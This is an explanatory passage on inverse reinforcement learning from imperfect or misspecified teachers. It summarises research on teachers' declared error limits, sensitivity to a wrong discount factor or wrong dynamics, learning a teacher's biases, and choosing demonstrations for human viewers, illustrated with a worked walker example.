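A learner can also use an estimate of how bad each teacher is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several imperfect teachers, each with a declared limit on how far its behavior falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward under which all the teachers stay within their limits.

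In the walker example, if the teacher's choices are at most 5 steps worse than optimal, the detour in state 300 implies a penalty of at least 295 for crossing the field, and the choice of mud in state 301 implies a penalty of at most 306. This leaves ten states undecided, while a flawless teacher would have left none.

If the declared limits on their errors are exact, bad teachers can be as useful as good ones. Suppose one teacher takes the detour in state 350 and wastes at most 49.5 steps. The penalty for crossing the muddy field must then be at least 300.5 steps. Another teacher crosses it in state 250 and wastes at most 50.5 steps, so the penalty is also at most 300.5, and the two wrong choices together determine it exactly. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that the learner doesn't need a nearly optimal teacher, as long as the teachers' errors are close to their declared limits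 and together rule out every seriously wrong reward.

The declared limits have to be correct, though. If the first teacher claims to waste at most 40 steps, the learner concludes that the penalty for the field is at least 310 and rules out the true value. Even with correct limits, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

The paper also proves that two common methods for learning from imperfect teachers can go wrong on data from which its own method recovers nearly the right set of rewards. One fits a maximum entropy model with a separate noise level for each teacher, and the other learns from a ranking of the teachers. The maximum entropy method tends to give high rewards to whatever the teachers do often, including their habitual mistakes.

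### When the teacher is wrong in a consistent way

Extra demonstrations expose slips because slips eventually contradict the rest of the data, but a consistent bias may never contradict it. For example, the teacher who believes the field is 120 cells wide makes 1,000 choices that all fit a mud cost of about 3.6.

The learner's model of the teacher, or *behavioral model*, can be written as a rule f that gives the policy a teacher with a particular reward would follow. The learner looks for a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) is the policy it observed. If the teacher has the reward R* and actually follows a different rule g, the learner ends up with

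f(R̂) = g(R*)

and R̂ may be quite different from R*. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far g can differ from f before R̂ leads to the wrong behavior, for a learner with unlimited data. Their answer depends on the model:

- **A flawless teacher.** This model tolerates no deviation at all.
- **A Boltzmann teacher**, who follows the exp(αQ) model. The learner still finds a reward with the right best policies if the real teacher gives every action some chance and the best action the highest chance. The exact probabilities don't matter.
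- **A teacher who maximizes causal entropy.** If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, and not only identify the best ones, this model tolerates only a wrong value for how much the teacher likes randomness. The Boltzmann model similarly tolerates only a wrong α.

None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Suppose a teacher can go home directly for a reward of 1 or through a second town for a reward of 0 on each leg, and it goes directly. The learner believes the teacher's discount factor is 0.88 when it is 0.9, and infers a reward of −88 for the first leg through the town and +100 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.88, the longer way is worth −88 + 0.88 × 100 = 0, so going directly is best, which matches what the teacher did. With the correct discount factor, the longer way is worth −88 + 0.9 × 100 = 2, and the learner takes it.

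That paper treats any difference in the best policies as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure the learned reward's error on a scale from 0, where the two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated rewards score near 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however slight, can put the learned reward at 0.5 or more.

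They also prove that no behavioral model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small error when the observed policy is slightly off. For example, a Boltzmann teacher with α = 1 takes a street 50.25% of the time if it's better than the alternative by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it's worse by 0.01. Opposite preferences therefore change the teacher's behavior by only half a percentage point. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can nearly cancel each other out, as −88 and +100 do.

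A learner can also be wrong about the options the teacher had. If someone has locked the gate to the detour in state 300, the teacher has to cross the mud there, and the learner loses its lower limit on the cost. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Is the human model's error a disaster or a nuisance?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also start with a bad case, which they can construct for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations. The teacher's behavior is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state, but the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the teacher's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, though, and they consider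 this unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem is more hopeful. If the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward by at least some amount b as the reward parameters change, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/b) · D

where D is the average difference between the teacher's action probabilities and the model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Halving D then halves the bound, so better models of people give better guarantees. The curvature condition is a strong one. In the walker's world b is practically zero, because the teacher's choice in state 1 is a foregone conclusion at any plausible mud cost. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

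Their experiments support the hopeful view. In grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated teachers who underestimated how often moves go wrong, misjudged the engines' power, cared too much about the near future or were still learning the task. Small differences in behavior led to small errors in the reward. They then collected landings from 10 people, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a cloned policy to imitate them. As they moved the learner's model of the teacher from a near-perfect pilot toward this policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily.

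In each of these experiments, the unknown reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which resembles the walker's case. The errors may have stayed modest because the reward classes were small. A learner that estimates only a landing position can't infer an odd pair of rewards like −88 and +100.

Skalse and Abate object that the hopeful theorem assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that rewards with only slightly different parameters can imply opposite preferences. They conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about people's preferences may be "prohibitively difficult." The two groups disagree more about how likely the bad cases are than about the mathematics. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward class could remove some of these cases, as long as the class still contains the true reward.

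The walker's world shows the effect such a restriction can have. Suppose the teacher discounts by a factor of 0.999 per step and the learner assumes no discounting. The teacher then switches to the mud between states 336 and 337, and the learner infers a mud penalty of about 3.365 instead of 3.005. A 0.1% mistake about discounting produces a 12% error in the penalty, but the learner still infers that mud is about three times as bad as dry ground.

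### Learning how the teacher errs

A learner generally can't infer both a teacher's reward and the teacher's biases from the same behavior. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, credit this result to Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who also showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. The walker's choices are consistent with a teacher who dislikes mud and chooses well, but equally consistent with one who enjoys walking, especially through mud, and always picks the option it likes least.

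Behavior on tasks with a known reward can separate the teacher's belief from its reward. Suppose the learner watches the teacher who believes the crossing is 120 cells long while gravel covers the field, and both know that a gravel cell costs 2. The teacher takes the detour in state 239 and crosses in state 241, so the learner can infer that it expects 120 cells. Two demonstrations on mud, in states 360 and 361, then put the mud cost between 3 and 3.0083. The learner gets all 1,000 states right, using four demonstrations instead of two.

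Schwarzer and colleagues apply this idea without an explicit model of the teacher. They collect behavior from many earlier tasks with known rewards and train a network to predict the reward directly from the behavior. With enough data, its predictions approach the best possible guess, even if the teachers gesture toward a goal instead of trying to reach it. The method came close to the maximum score on an existing test with flawed demonstrators. But the designer has to collect data from the earlier tasks first, and the new teacher has to make the same kinds of mistakes as the earlier ones.

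Hong and colleagues report that Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that learners could infer the reward better from an irrational teacher than from an optimal one if they knew the type of irrationality.

### When the learner isn't the kind the teacher expects

The teacher can also be wrong about the learner. Suppose it expects a copier that does whatever the teacher did in the demonstrated state with the most similar detour length. Demonstrations in states 150 and 451 are enough for this copier, because the correct action changes at their midpoint, 300.5. But a reward learner can infer from them only that crossing the field costs between 150 and 451, which leaves 300 states undecided. If the teacher instead expects a reward learner, demonstrations in states 300 and 301 are enough. A copier that sees only an arbitrary name for each place would learn the correct action in just those two of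 the 1,000 states.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested this kind of mismatch on programs and people. They wanted people to be able to predict the rest of an AI system's behavior from a few examples. They chose some sets of examples for a viewer who copies from similar states, and used Brown and Niekum's algorithm to choose others for a viewer who infers a reward and plans. One task was a 9 × 9 grid with colored cells, and another was an HIV treatment simulator with four possible drug combinations.

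The table shows how often simulated viewers predicted the correct action in states outside the examples, for the sets that the researchers later showed to people.

| Examples chosen for | Grid, copier | Grid, reward learner | HIV, copier | HIV, reward learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copier | 63% | 20% | 89% | 44% |
| A reward learner | 24% | 91% | 76% | 91% |

In the grid, a learner shown examples chosen for the other type of learner did little better than chance, which is 20% with five actions. The researchers picked these sets because they showed the mismatch clearly. Averages over 75 runs mostly showed the same pattern, though in a small version of Pac-Man the reward learner did about as well with the copier's examples as with its own.

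They then gave the examples to 147 people recruited online, each of whom saw one set and predicted nine actions. In the HIV task, 78% described copying from similar patients, and only one person described reasoning about the goal. People who saw the copier's examples got 45% right, while those who saw the reward learner's examples got 33%. Copying makes sense here because a person who doesn't know how the drugs change the blood tests can't plan, whatever the goal is.

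In the grid, where planning is easy, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify. The type of examples made no difference (38% against 37%). People who described inferring a goal got 66% right and those who described copying got 27%, but these groups were small and self-selected, so the people who inferred a goal may have understood the task better. Some participants also used features that the researchers had ruled out, such as a cell's position on the screen.

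Someone teaching people therefore can't assume that a set chosen for one type of learner will work for another, even within a single task. Lage and colleagues suggest involving the person in choosing examples, so the teacher can find out how that person reasons. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) continues this line of work by treating the choice of demonstrations for a human viewer as a Bayesian inference problem.
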